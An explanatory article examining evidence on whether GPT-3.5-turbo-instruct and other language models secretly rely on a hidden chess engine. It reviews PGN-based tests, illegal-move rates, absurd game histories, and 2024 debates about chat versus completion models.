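# Do chess-playing language models contain a hidden chess engine? The evidence and the tests

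## What a hidden chess engine in a language model could be

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of which has nothing to do with chess. A chess engine, such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero, is a program built specifically to choose chess moves. In September 2023, users found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model, played chess at about the level of a strong club player. Many of them suspected that OpenAI had connected the model to a chess engine.

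Someone who plays a chess-playing language model over the internet sees only its moves. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave alike in every situation, actual or possible, and still process information differently inside. Chess sites face a practical version of this problem when they suspect a member of cheating, because they have little evidence besides the moves. Language models are harder to discuss because "hidden engine" can mean several things, some of which would amount to a developer deceiving its customers, while others would be a surprising by-product of ordinary training.

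### How a language model produces a move

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training a network for next-token prediction just means adjusting its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability.

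To get a chess move out of this, one gives the model the record of a game so far and lets it continue the record. The usual format is PGN, or Portable Game Notation, which readers of the newsgroup rec.games.chess set out in their *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994). A very short game looks like this:

`1. e4 c5 2. Nf3`

In the game text "1. e4 c5 2. Nf3", White moved a pawn to e4, Black moved a pawn to c5, and White moved a knight to f3. It is now Black's turn, so if a language model continues the text with "d6" or "Nc6", it has made a move. After each reply, the new move is added to the text and the model continues it again. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) also put a header before the moves, like those in files of master games. It named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players and gave their ratings as 2900 and 2800.

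In PGN, a move such as "Nf3" gives the piece and its destination but not its starting square. The reader has to work out that White has two knights and that only the one on g1 can reach f3. To continue the record sensibly forty moves into a game, a program must have some way of tracking where all the pieces are.

FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) is the other common format. It describes a single position and drops the history. The position above becomes:

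`rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The first field describes the board row by row, from Black's side to White's. Capital letters are white pieces, small letters are black pieces, and digits give the number of consecutive empty squares. The other fields give, in order, the side to move (b for Black), the remaining castling rights, the square for a possible en passant capture (none here), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number.

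White could have played the same moves in the other order, 1. Nf3 c5 2. e4. The pieces end up on the same squares, so the first field of the FEN line is identical, and only the en passant square and the half-move count differ. But the PGN text differs from the first move on. A program that reads PGN as text therefore gets two different inputs for what a chess player would call one position, which is useful for testing.

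As Carlini stresses, a language model produces what is likely to follow in the kind of text it is given, and this is usually a good move because most games that people post online are good. But nothing in next-token prediction aims at winning or forces the move to be legal. A basic measurement for language models is therefore the illegal-move rate, the share of a model's answers that break the rules in the given position. Measuring this would be pointless for an engine, which generates its candidate moves from the rules.

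### How a chess engine produces a move

A conventional engine combines two parts, search and evaluation. Evaluation assigns a number to a position, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. Search plays out moves and replies, applies the evaluation to the positions at the end, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. The Stockfish project's FAQ explains this procedure under its standard name, minimax. For a search of one move and one reply with White to play:

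value of the position = max over White's moves of (min over Black's replies of the evaluation)

Suppose White has two possible moves. Black's replies to the first lead to positions worth +3 and −5, and Black's replies to the second lead to positions worth +0.2 and +0.4. Black would choose −5 after the first move and +0.2 after the second, so the engine plays the second move.

The engine then repeats the search, going one half-move deeper each time. The number of lines grows so fast that examining all of them becomes impractical at a depth of eight or ten half-moves, even for a program that evaluates millions of positions a second. Engines therefore prune the search by dropping unpromising branches, which they may return to later. At a depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each half-move.

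Chess engines can use neural networks too, so a neural network doesn't distinguish a language model from an engine. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the network that Stockfish has used since 2020 to evaluate positions for its search. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes one of Leela Chess Zero's networks as near-superhuman without any search. A hidden engine therefore need not contain a search, and evidence that a language model doesn't search would not show that no chess program is involved. Engines do all choose their moves from the current position, and the earlier moves matter only for details such as castling rights and draws by repetition.

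### Elo rating and centipawn loss

Two measures of strength recur in this subject, and people misread both of them fairly often.

An Elo rating is used to predict match results. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the standard formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. The formula uses only rating differences, so someone has to anchor the scale to players with known ratings. According to Stockfish's FAQ, ratings from groups with different reference points cannot be compared. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster's blitz rating on the website Lichess at 2730, a rating that few players reach on the international chess federation's list. They estimate ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.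 These estimates can be compared with the Lichess figure of 2730, but not with a club player's federation rating.

Centipawn loss is the difference, in hundredths of a pawn, between an engine's evaluations of the best move it can find and the move the player chose. The average over a game is a rough measure of accuracy. ChessBase's *Centipawn Analysis*, a help page for the company's chess software, gives values of 15 to 25 for strong grandmasters in long games and 30 to 60 for club players. ChessBase introduced the measure to help spot human players who secretly consult an engine. It warns that a low value in one game proves nothing, since club players sometimes manage 10, and this warning also applies to language models.

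The same centipawn loss can also matter much more in one position than in another. Lichess converts an engine's evaluation *c*, in centipawns, into a winning chance with a formula that simplifies to 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368*c*)) per cent. Losing 300 centipawns from an equal position lowers a player's winning chance from 50% to about 25%, while losing 300 from a position worth +1000 lowers it only from about 98% to 93%. An average over many positions mixes the two cases. Engine evaluations are also only estimates, because chess remains unsolved. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) accordingly treats them as accurate enough to measure the large errors that language models make, without claiming that they are exact.

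### Four explanations for good moves

The simplest possibility is an **external engine**, a separate program such as Stockfish that chooses the moves instead of the language model. Software around the model could detect a chess game, work out the position, send it to the engine and insert the engine's move into the reply, all without the user knowing. A model could also call an engine openly as a tool, as a chat assistant calls a calculator. *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete*, by Jacobs, describes a 2025 tournament for language models whose rules barred external engines so that the moves would come from the models themselves.

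A **specialist component** is a separate neural network, or an add-on set of weights, that is trained for chess and used when the input is chess. Bhaskar and colleagues built one openly, and their design shows what a secret version would involve. They took a Leela network with 240 million parameters and a general language model with about 3 billion, froze both, and trained a bridge between them. Extra layers at regular points in the language model let it draw on the chess network's internal activity while it writes. The combined system takes in a position and a question and answers in ordinary English. It never calls an outside program, so an inspector who watched the network traffic for a call to Stockfish would find nothing.

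Large language models often have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the network's sub-networks, called experts. Despite the name, these experts normally train together on the same general text, and none is assigned to chess. If one of them came to handle much of the chess, that would fall under the next explanation.

**Learned chess skill** is chess ability that the model acquires in its own weights through ordinary training on many games. The internet contains a vast number of games in PGN, and a network that gets better at predicting them gets better at producing plausible moves. There is no second program or separate network. The developer may still have encouraged the skill deliberately. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, reports that GPT-4's training data included PGN games, but only those between players rated 1800 or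 higher, so someone evidently chose to include chess and leave out weaker players.

The remaining possibility is **general reasoning**, in which the model works out a move from the rules and the position using methods it also applies to other problems. A clever adult who learned the rules yesterday plays in roughly this way, slowly and with little chess knowledge to recall. The model may reason in writing, as many recent models do, listing candidate moves and likely replies before it answers, or it may reason inside the network with no written trace.

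Only some of these explanations would mean that the developer had hidden something. People have to deliberately build a silent connection to an engine or a separately trained chess network, and they are concealing something if they then present the moves as the language model's own work, but not if they disclose the tool. A model with free use of a computer might also start an engine that happens to be installed there, without anyone having planned it. Learned skill and general reasoning can both arise without anyone wanting a chess player. A company that doesn't mention the chess games in its training data is being secretive about its data, which is much more ordinary than hiding an engine.

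### Where learned skill and general reasoning meet

In principle, an external engine is clearly distinct from the other possibilities because another program chooses the move, but there is no sharp line between learned skill and general reasoning.

Memorizing positions from many games would not get a language model far in chess. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which already makes 400 possible openings, and most games diverge from all earlier games well before they end. To continue such a game legally, a model has to do something equivalent to updating a board. Carlini notes that it must also look a step ahead, because a move that exposes one's own king to capture is illegal. Marosi and Antal (2026) report in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that chess models trained only on games without a single check still tended, when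 a check did arise, to prefer whichever of two moves was legal in that position. The models cannot have copied this from earlier examples of answering a check, which is a reason to think that the computation is real. However, they learned it entirely from chess games, and the result does not imply that the same weights would help with a logic puzzle.

General reasoning depends on memory. A player who calculates "if I take, the rook takes back" has already picked the capture out of thirty-odd legal moves, mostly from experience. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example of this dependence. The researchers sample several continuations of a position from a model that has only learned to predict human games, merge those that start with the same moves into a tree, and write out the tree branch by branch. They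 then train a model to produce this kind of text before it chooses a move. The text resembles an engine's search, but its branches all come from the pretrained model's predictions, without any external search.

The more useful questions are therefore how much of a model's chess relies on mechanisms it also uses for other problems, and how well it plays in positions unlike those in its training games. A model may do real computation about the board and still have a narrow shortcut, a mechanism that produces good scores on one kind of task without the broader ability people infer from them.

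### The logic of a test

The four explanations for a model's chess predict different play in some situations, so behavioural experiments can help separate them, unlike Block's two systems, which agree in all possible behaviour. The method is to change something that should affect play under one explanation but not under another, and see whether the play changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons, which a program could sort by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by the object's location. All three rules score equally well on ordinary test pictures, but the pixel-counting rule fails when the objects vary randomly in size. In chess, a game can reach the same position through a natural sequence of moves or an absurd one. An engine that receives only the position will play equally well after either, but a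 model that continues the text receives two very different texts. If its play gets worse after the absurd history, that is strong evidence against a plain external engine. Unchanged play is much weaker evidence for one, because a language model that keeps good track of the board could also play equally well after both.

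## GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the first tests, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. It was a completion model, which continued the text a user sent instead of taking turns in a conversation as ChatGPT does. There was little reason to expect anything remarkable from it, since OpenAI described its capabilities as similar to those of "GPT-3 era models" (quoted in Willison, 2024) and GPT-4 had already been available for six months.

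### The discovery

On the day of the release, Slatton (2023) announced on Twitter that the new model could play chess at around 1800 Elo. Slatton had earlier reported trying to build a chess bot with the chat version of GPT-4, hoping for about 1000 Elo, and failing completely. Even with long instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason in writing, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one half-move ahead.

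For the new model, Slatton dropped all this help and sent only the game record in PGN, under a heading that made it look like a grandmaster game. Slatton copied in Stockfish's moves by hand. The model beat Stockfish at level 4 (1700 by Slatton's estimate), lost respectably to level 5 (2000), and never attempted an illegal move. Slatton blamed GPT-4's failure on the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, an explanation that others examined more closely in 2024. Boris Power, an OpenAI employee, had earlier given the figure of 1800 on Twitter, apparently for GPT-4, and had added that he didn't think anything about it was in print.

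A few games typed in by hand can't establish a rating, but Slatton's thread soon quoted a message from someone who had run a larger test, with 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. About 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal, the longest game lasted 147 moves, and the writer also estimated its rating at about 1800 Elo. The thread doesn't name the writer, who was almost certainly Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher. A forum post, *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, credits Karvonen with a public code repository for testing language models at chess, and mentions games there between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, many of which GPT-4 lost by proposing an illegal move. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) links to a repository of this kind called chess_gpt_eval.

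People in the thread were already looking for explanations. One pointed out that someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier, and thought this probably explained why the new model was so much better than GPT-4. Another asked how much chess the model had trained on. The reply was that nobody knew, although a database of every professional game ever played would take up only a few gigabytes.

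Slatton also noticed that, in games it lost to stronger versions of Stockfish, the model would make a bad move and then, when it continued the record for the other side, correctly predict the reply that punished it. Slatton therefore thought that adding a tiny amount of search would lift the model above 2000. An engine's search normally catches this kind of mistake, so the pattern suggests a player that doesn't search. This is only mild evidence against a hidden engine, though, because some engine networks play well without search and Stockfish makes mistakes on purpose at low settings.

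### Strength over 439 games

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) aimed to replace the anecdotes with statistics on a budget of $100. He generated 878 games with four OpenAI models, including 573 with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Of these 573, 439 were ordinary games against Stockfish, which was set to skill levels with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000.

The model finished 369 of the 439 games without an illegal output and scored 142 points in them, or 38%. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 38% is about 80 points weaker than the average opponent, and Acher calculated a rating of 1743. When he counted every illegal output as a loss, the score fell to 32% and the rating to 1696. His final estimate was 1750, give or take 50. It depends on the ratings he assumed for Stockfish's skill levels, which vary with the program's version and the hardware. Acher first thought that 1750 would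 put the model in the top 30% of blitz players on Lichess, but he changed this to the top 15% after a reader reminded him that Lichess ratings run higher than federation ratings.

Acher also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks among likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. The model's rating in legal games was 1789 at temperature 0 and only 1573 at temperature 0.8. Acher collected this data for another purpose, but it is useful evidence about a hidden engine. If outside software were inserting Stockfish's moves into the replies, randomness in the model's choice of tokens would have no obvious way to lower its rating by about 200 points.

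The heading above the game record made much less difference. Acher's standard heading was for an invented 2024 world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. His alternative was for a tournament in Rennes, with garbled names and lower ratings, and the model played about equally well under both. But the lower ratings were still 2737 and 2612, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would have played under a heading for a game between two beginners.

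### The illegal outputs

An illegal output ended 70 of Acher's 439 games, or 16%, even though 99.7% of the model's 23,066 moves were legal, the same rate as in the earlier measurement. The model averaged about 50 moves per game, and a 0.3% chance of failure at each of 50 moves gives a 14% chance of at least one failure.

Most of these outputs weren't attempts to move a piece at all. Sorted by type, Acher's list looks like this:

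| Output | Games | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| "1-0", or "1-" | 53 | the result of a game that White has won |
| a capture such as "gxh8=" | 6 | a pawn promotion with the new piece missing |
| text starting with "{" | 5 | the beginning of a written comment |
| a move such as "Nxa3" | 6 | a real move that broke the rules |

In a PGN file, the result follows the last move, so "1-0" ends the record with a win for White. The model was playing Black in all but one of the games where it produced "1-0". Acher had Stockfish evaluate 48 of the final positions. Of these, 19 had a forced checkmate, 25 had a large advantage for one side, and only 4 were unclear.

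Acher considered whether the model was resigning when it output "1-0". He concluded that the output was an accident of text completion but reflected an accurate judgement of the position. Players normally resign before checkmate, so the records of their games tend to stop in positions like these, and "1-0" is then the right continuation. The heading probably contributed too, since both of Acher's headings gave the result as "1-0" before the first move. The opposite result, "0-1", never appears among the illegal outputs, although the model played most of its games as White and must have reached many lost positions. A player who resigned hopeless games would have done so with both colours, whereas a program completing a text that already declares White the winner has a reason to do so only as Black. Carlini, whose heading announced a draw, saw no invalid move in at least a few thousand.

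The comments are also evidence against a hidden engine. One began with the code that chess sites use to store the time on a player's clock. Another began "{(Leko-G", apparently an annotator's reference to a game by the grandmaster Peter Leko. Such fragments are common in the game files that people share online, but engines don't use them.

This leaves six games, or 1.4%, in which the model attempted an actual move that was illegal. It typically moved a pinned piece, which exposes the king, or jumped over another piece. The games were often long, up to 174 moves, so the model kept reasonable track of the board well beyond the point where it could have been repeating a known game.

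GPT-4 in chat form failed differently. It produced an illegal output in 30 of its 94 games against Stockfish, and almost all of these were real moves that broke the rules. Its rating was around 1300. The chat model GPT-3.5-turbo produced illegal outputs in 28 of 30 games, and text-davinci-003, an older completion model, did so in 72 of 73. The chat format therefore can't explain all of these failures, because text-davinci-003 didn't use it.

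### Strange opponents and strange openings

A player who relies on familiar games should struggle in unfamiliar ones. Acher tried two ways of creating unfamiliar games. In 61 games, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct faced a program that chose legal moves at random. The model won 44 and drew one by repetition. The other 16 ended in an illegal output, which was always either an unfinished promotion or the start of a comment.

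In another 73 games, Acher had a program play ten random opening moves before the model and Stockfish took over. Someone had claimed on Twitter that GPT models played very badly after such openings, but withdrew the claim because the experiment was unreliable. Acher's games supported the withdrawal, since 71 of the 73 had no illegal moves, a better record than in the ordinary games.

He gave no rating for these games because one side usually had a clear advantage after ten random moves, so the results would have been a poor measure of either player's strength. The 73 games show that the model could still move legally after a strange start, but not that it played well, since a model might track the pieces perfectly and choose poor moves anyway.

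### Playing what people play

Because the likely move is usually also a good one, ordinary games do little to separate a language model from an engine. Carlini looked for a position where the likely move is bad and found it in the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White's second move brings the king forward:

`1. e4 e5 2. Ke2`

Bringing the king out on move two is a terrible move for White, and Black should develop the pieces and enjoy the advantage. The model instead replied 2... Ke7, bringing out its own king, which is one of the worst moves available, even though the heading still named Kasparov and Carlsen as the players. Carlini guessed that people who play this opening, the Bongcloud, usually aren't playing a serious game, and that their opponents tend to join in. Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, two of the best players in the world, once did this themselves.

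Unlike the model, Stockfish would take the free advantage, and it has no concept of a joke. A developer could weaken an engine until it sometimes made moves as bad as 2... Ke7, but those moves would appear in all kinds of positions, not specifically where people make them for fun. Carlini describes only this one example, so it is better evidence of what kind of thing the model does than of how often it does it.

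An accident during one of Carlini's games is just as informative. PGN writes kingside castling as "O-O" and queenside castling as "O-O-O". A colleague of Carlini's castled kingside, and the software sent the model a record ending in "O-O" with no space after it. The model continued with "-O", which is not a chess move but changes the opponent's move to queenside castling. A program that worked out the position and passed it to an engine would have received a legal move for Black. Carlini fixed the problem by adding a space in that one case.

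Carlini also tested the model on tactical puzzles from Lichess, whose database has 3.5 million taken from real games. Each puzzle has a rating, based roughly on how often people solve it. The database gives the positions in FEN, but the model played well only from a full game record, so Carlini traced several thousand puzzles back to their original games and used those records. The model had to find every move of the solution, and an illegal move counted as a failure. Carlini expected puzzles to be the hardest test, since the model wasn't looking ahead and only predicted the next word.

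The puzzles in the main comparison were rated from 400 to 2400, and the model's individual results didn't closely follow difficulty. It solved one puzzle rated 2600, in which the right move was a queen capture that looked like a blunder because a pawn appeared to defend the square. The capture works only because the pawn has to stay where it is to prevent a back-rank checkmate. Yet the model failed on others that Carlini calls truly trivial, including one where it only had to push a pawn but moved a different pawn. An engine strong enough to find the queen capture by calculation would normally have found the pawn push too, but a program that has picked up patterns from human games could easily find one and miss the other.

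Stronger evidence for imitation came a year later. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, measured how often programs chose the same move as the human player in blitz games from Lichess. They excluded opening moves and moves made in a hurry, which left 884,049 positions. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct matched the human move 53.7% of the time. Maia, a set of networks built specifically to predict human moves, matched it 51.6% of the time, even though Zhang and colleagues used the version closest to the players' ratings for each game. Their own system, Allie, reached 55.7%.

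A general text model predicted human chess moves better than Maia, a model built for that task. This may be partly because the text model receives the whole game so far, while Maia receives only a description of the board. An engine that always plays the best move would mispredict every human mistake, and club players often make mistakes.

### One board, two histories

In the most informative of these experiments, Carlini took positions from the puzzle test and used a program called proofgame to construct a legal sequence of moves leading to each one. The constructed games ended in the same positions as the real games, but their moves were absurd. In one, a player gives up the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gives the knight away too.

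With the absurd history in place of the real one, the model was only about half as good at solving the puzzles.

If hidden software had been passing these games to Stockfish, Stockfish would have received the same position in both cases and run the same search. The few details that do depend on the history, such as castling rights, rarely decide a puzzle. Some engines include a little randomness, and this could change single answers, but it would change them equally often under both histories. In symbols, if *s* is the position that a history *h* leads to, then for an engine

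P(move | *h*) = P(move | *s*)

and two histories with the same *s* must give the same success rate.

A program that imitates human games has a reason to care about the history, because the earlier moves are evidence about who is playing. Nobody who plays at master level gives away a queen to promote a pawn to a knight and then gives away the knight. After such a start, the most likely continuation is another bad move. If *r* stands for the strength of the players, a good predictor computes something like

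P(move | *h*) = sum over *r* of P(move | *s*, *r*) × P(*r* | *h*)

The two histories share the first factor, what players of a given strength do in the position, but differ in the second, how probable that strength is given the moves so far.

In an invented example, strong players find the winning move in a puzzle 80% of the time and make a tempting mistake 10% of the time, while weak players find the win 20% of the time and make the mistake 60% of the time. After a sensible game, the predictor might assign a 90% chance that the players are strong. The winning move then gets a probability of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and the mistake gets 15%. After an absurd game, the chance that the players are strong might be 20%, which gives the winning move 32% and the mistake 50%. Even software that always takes the most probable move will switch from the solution to the mistake, although the predictor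 tracks the board equally accurately in both cases.

Carlini first suggested that the model might adapt to the apparent skill of the players. Carlini's second explanation was that the odd sequence of moves may have damaged the model's internal picture of the board, so that some pieces were in the wrong places. In that case, the model would be playing as well as it can from a partly incorrect board rather than imitating a weak player.

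The experiment can't show whether the model lost track of the pieces or imitated weak players, because Carlini counted illegal moves and legal but wrong moves as the same failure. Separate counts would have helped, since a model that has lost track of the pieces should make noticeably more illegal moves after the absurd history, while a model that imitates weak players should make bad but legal moves. Acher's 73 games with random openings slightly favour imitation, because the model almost never made an illegal move in them. But ten random moves are a much milder disturbance than a whole game of nonsense, and a player can often find a legal move with an imperfect picture of the board.

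Experiments on a much smaller model suggest that both interpretations may be partly right. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tested a network trained only on chess games. The network won 69.6% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when games began after 20 random moves. Adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with skilled players raised the win rate after random moves to 43.2%. Much of the lost strength was therefore still available, which fits imitation, but the adjustment did not restore all of it.

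For comparison, Karvonen, commenting online as karvonenadam, also tested two levels of Stockfish against each other with random openings. Level 2 beat level 0 in 81.2% of games both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, with 5,000 games in each condition.

### What was left of the suspicion

Carlini's two interpretations differ on what went wrong inside the model, but in both, the model chose its moves from the text of the game. An ordinary external engine that receives only the position can't produce the drop under either interpretation. The smaller oddities support this, because outside software that fetched moves from Stockfish wouldn't answer a joke with a joke, add "-O" to the opponent's castling or break off to start an annotation.

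The tests of 2023 don't rule out an external engine, but defending the idea requires a separate assumption for nearly every result. The hidden software might call Stockfish only when a game looks normal and leave strange games to the language model, which would explain the drop in performance after absurd game histories. It might also weaken the engine and mix in human-looking mistakes. This would be a laborious way to make an engine look like a text predictor, and OpenAI would have had to attach it to a minor completion model while leaving GPT-4, its best-known product, to play at a rating of around 1300.

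The same evidence does very little to rule out a specialist component that is itself a language model. If OpenAI had trained a separate network on PGN files and switched to it whenever a game record arrived, that network would read the same text as the main model and predict the next token in the same way. It would play along with the Bongcloud if players in its training games did, produce "1-0" in lost positions, begin comments if the files contained comments, and play worse after an absurd game history. Karvonen's network is a separate chess model of this type, and it plays much worse after odd openings.

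Such a component would also have taken little compute to build. Karvonen trained a network with 50 million parameters on 5 million games, using four consumer graphics cards for one day, and it reached about 1300 Elo. A version with a few more days of training reached 1500, within 300 points of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Karvonen concluded that any language model that sees a few million games will learn to play, so the larger model's chess wasn't magic. This is a good argument that OpenAI didn't need a hidden component, but not that it didn't have one, because the same result shows how easily the company could have built it.

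Ordinary training on many games remained the simpler explanation because it required only suitable data. Karvonen, again writing as karvonenadam, guessed that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had learned from a collection of games like the one in GPT-4's training data.

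## Why one model played well and others did not, 2024

In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models at chess and published the results in "Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess". GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct still played well, but the others played terribly, even though they included newer models from OpenAI and its competitors that were better at almost everything else. The results revived the suspicion of a hidden engine, because chess skill that came from ordinary training should have carried over to newer and larger models.

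### Thirteen models against the weakest Stockfish

Dynomight had language models play chess against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty setting. *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* gives the number of models as 13. The first was a small version of Llama, Meta's family of models with downloadable weights, and the others included OpenAI models from the GPT and o1 series. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), Dynomight gave every model the same instructions to act as a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose the next move. Only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was competitive against Stockfish.

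No model could lose by breaking the rules. For the open models, Dynomight generated the list of legal moves and had the software block any output that didn't spell one of them. OpenAI's service didn't fully support this, so Dynomight asked OpenAI's models up to ten times and played a random legal move if every answer was illegal. These procedures have nearly the same effect. If *p*(*m*) is the probability that a model gives to a legal move *m*, the chance of playing it becomes roughly

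*p*(*m*) / (sum of *p* over all legal moves)

Any model with a moderate rate of illegal moves would rarely have failed all ten attempts and been given a random move. If half of a model's answers are illegal, ten independent attempts all fail about 0.1% of the time, compared with 35% if 90% are illegal. So the test mostly compared the quality of the models' legal moves, whereas many of GPT-4's earlier losses had come from illegal moves.

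A Hackaday reader thought this was too generous and suspected a leak. If Stockfish had supplied the legal moves in order from best to worst, a model that favoured the top of the list would have looked stronger than it was. But Dynomight used the list only with the open models, which played badly, so a leak of this kind couldn't have helped GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Readers in the Hacker News thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* found other complications. Dynomight had run the open models with compressed, less precise weights and at a temperature of 0.7, while OpenAI's models ran at the company's default temperature. The open models also played much worse when the prompt ended with a space, as in "1. e4 e5 2. ", than when it stopped at "2." A likely reason is that tokens for words and moves often include the preceding space. If the prompt already contains that space, the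 model has to begin the move with a token that seldom appears there in training text.

Details like these may have made the open models play somewhat worse. They don't explain why OpenAI's chat models did so badly, since Dynomight ran them through the same service as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and handled their illegal moves the same way.

Dynomight suggested four explanations. All sufficiently large base models might learn to play chess and then lose that ability when developers train them to follow instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct might have trained on more chess games than the others. Some difference in network design might matter. Or different kinds of training data might compete, so a model with a lot else to learn would learn little chess.

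Base and chat models from other companies differed much less at chess than OpenAI's did, which is evidence against the idea that instruction training destroys chess skill. If it did, those base models should still have had the skill, but they played badly too. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had also been through instruction training, as its name indicates, and Hackaday credited its chess to this training, which uses human feedback to make a model follow instructions. But OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a sibling model that also learned from human feedback, and the chat models played badly. Human feedback alone therefore can't explain why one model played well and the others played badly.

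### The accusation against OpenAI

Many readers had a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had made a special case for chess. In crescit_eundo's thread, the user swiftcoder suggested that the company had decided chess was a benchmark worth winning, had given GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct some special treatment, and hadn't bothered to repeat it for later models because the press lost interest. This would explain the oddest of Dynomight's results, that later models played worse. If the skill had come from general progress, it should have improved with each generation, but OpenAI could easily have left out special treatment it no longer needed.

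Secretly passing chess positions to an engine also wouldn't have been hard. Only a few chess notations are in common use, so software can recognise a game easily, and fetching a move from Stockfish would add very little delay. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model to see whether this happens. Commenters also mentioned precedents, such as compilers that recognise a benchmark program and output a prepared answer, and Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and changed how they ran.

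The accusers' evidence was the chess test in OpenAI's public collection of evaluations, which people had already pointed to in 2023. One commenter linked to the proposed change that added it and wrote "This is exactly it". The test is a reasonable lead because it shows that OpenAI had a way to measure chess ability before it released the model. But it doesn't show that the company trained a model to pass it, let alone that it installed an engine. The test was also available for OpenAI's other models, so it doesn't explain why the company would single out a minor completion model.

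The "special case" accusation was also ambiguous. The user dmurray asked whether it meant extra chess training or a copy of Stockfish running beside the model. Another user, Kiro, pointed out that a concealed engine would be a scandal, unlike what swiftcoder had suggested. Someone proposed settling the question by inventing a chess variant and seeing whether the model could play it. Dmurray and others replied that they would expect both kinds of model to fail, so a failure wouldn't show which kind it was.

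Dynomight argued against the engine theory, saying that such an arrangement would be fragile and that everyone in the company would know about it. OpenAI also tended to announce tools of this kind, such as Code Interpreter, which let ChatGPT run Python programs. These points add some weight to the evidence from the absurd game histories of 2023, but they are not proof, since companies do keep secrets.

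### A chess add-on instead of an engine

The commenter derefr proposed a version of the theory that avoids most of these objections. In this version, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct recognised chess notation and either silently passed the game to another language model, trained mostly on chess, or switched on a LoRA adapter for chess. derefr thought the adapter was more likely.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to specialise a network. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them. If *W* is one of the network's tables of weights, the adapted network uses

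*W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, they contain about 65,500 numbers between them, 0.4% as many. A company could store many such corrections and add whichever one suited the request.

Derefr also suggested that OpenAI might have used chess to test its switching system. General models played chess badly, so good play would show that the system worked. The test would remain useful as long as the general models didn't learn chess by themselves. An adapter dedicated to chess would also be less likely to lose its ability through training on other subjects.

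Several objections to the Stockfish explanation do not work against an adapted language model. Such a model still reads the text of the game, so the oddities of 2023 are no more evidence against it than against any other language model trained on chess. It also needs no fragile connection to an outside program. The objection about secrecy fails too, because everyone at OpenAI could have known about a project on automatic adapters without knowing that one of the test adapters had been trained on chess games.

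Another commenter asked why OpenAI would go to so much trouble, when training on human feedback was already known to damage models that had only learned to continue text. Derefr didn't dispute that the adapter theory was wrong, but said Dynomight hadn't refuted it. Derefr thought the better objection was that if OpenAI had such a system in 2023, its later models should have had it too. This objection has some force, although companies often abandon research projects.

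### Three examples and a repeated game

Soon after the first post, Dynomight added a note saying that the cause was now clear and that nobody had guessed it. The sequel followed within about a week. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises the theory as mainly a difference between completion models and chat models, in which presenting a game as a conversation makes the moves much worse.

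Dynomight reached this view by trying many prompts on GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI had released in 2024. Two changes helped most. One was to include three worked examples, each with an input and a valid move as the answer. The other, which Dynomight called "regurgitation", was to have the model repeat the whole game before adding its move. After the moves `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`, for instance, the model would not answer only `Nc6` but would write out

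`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6`

With changes like these, GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

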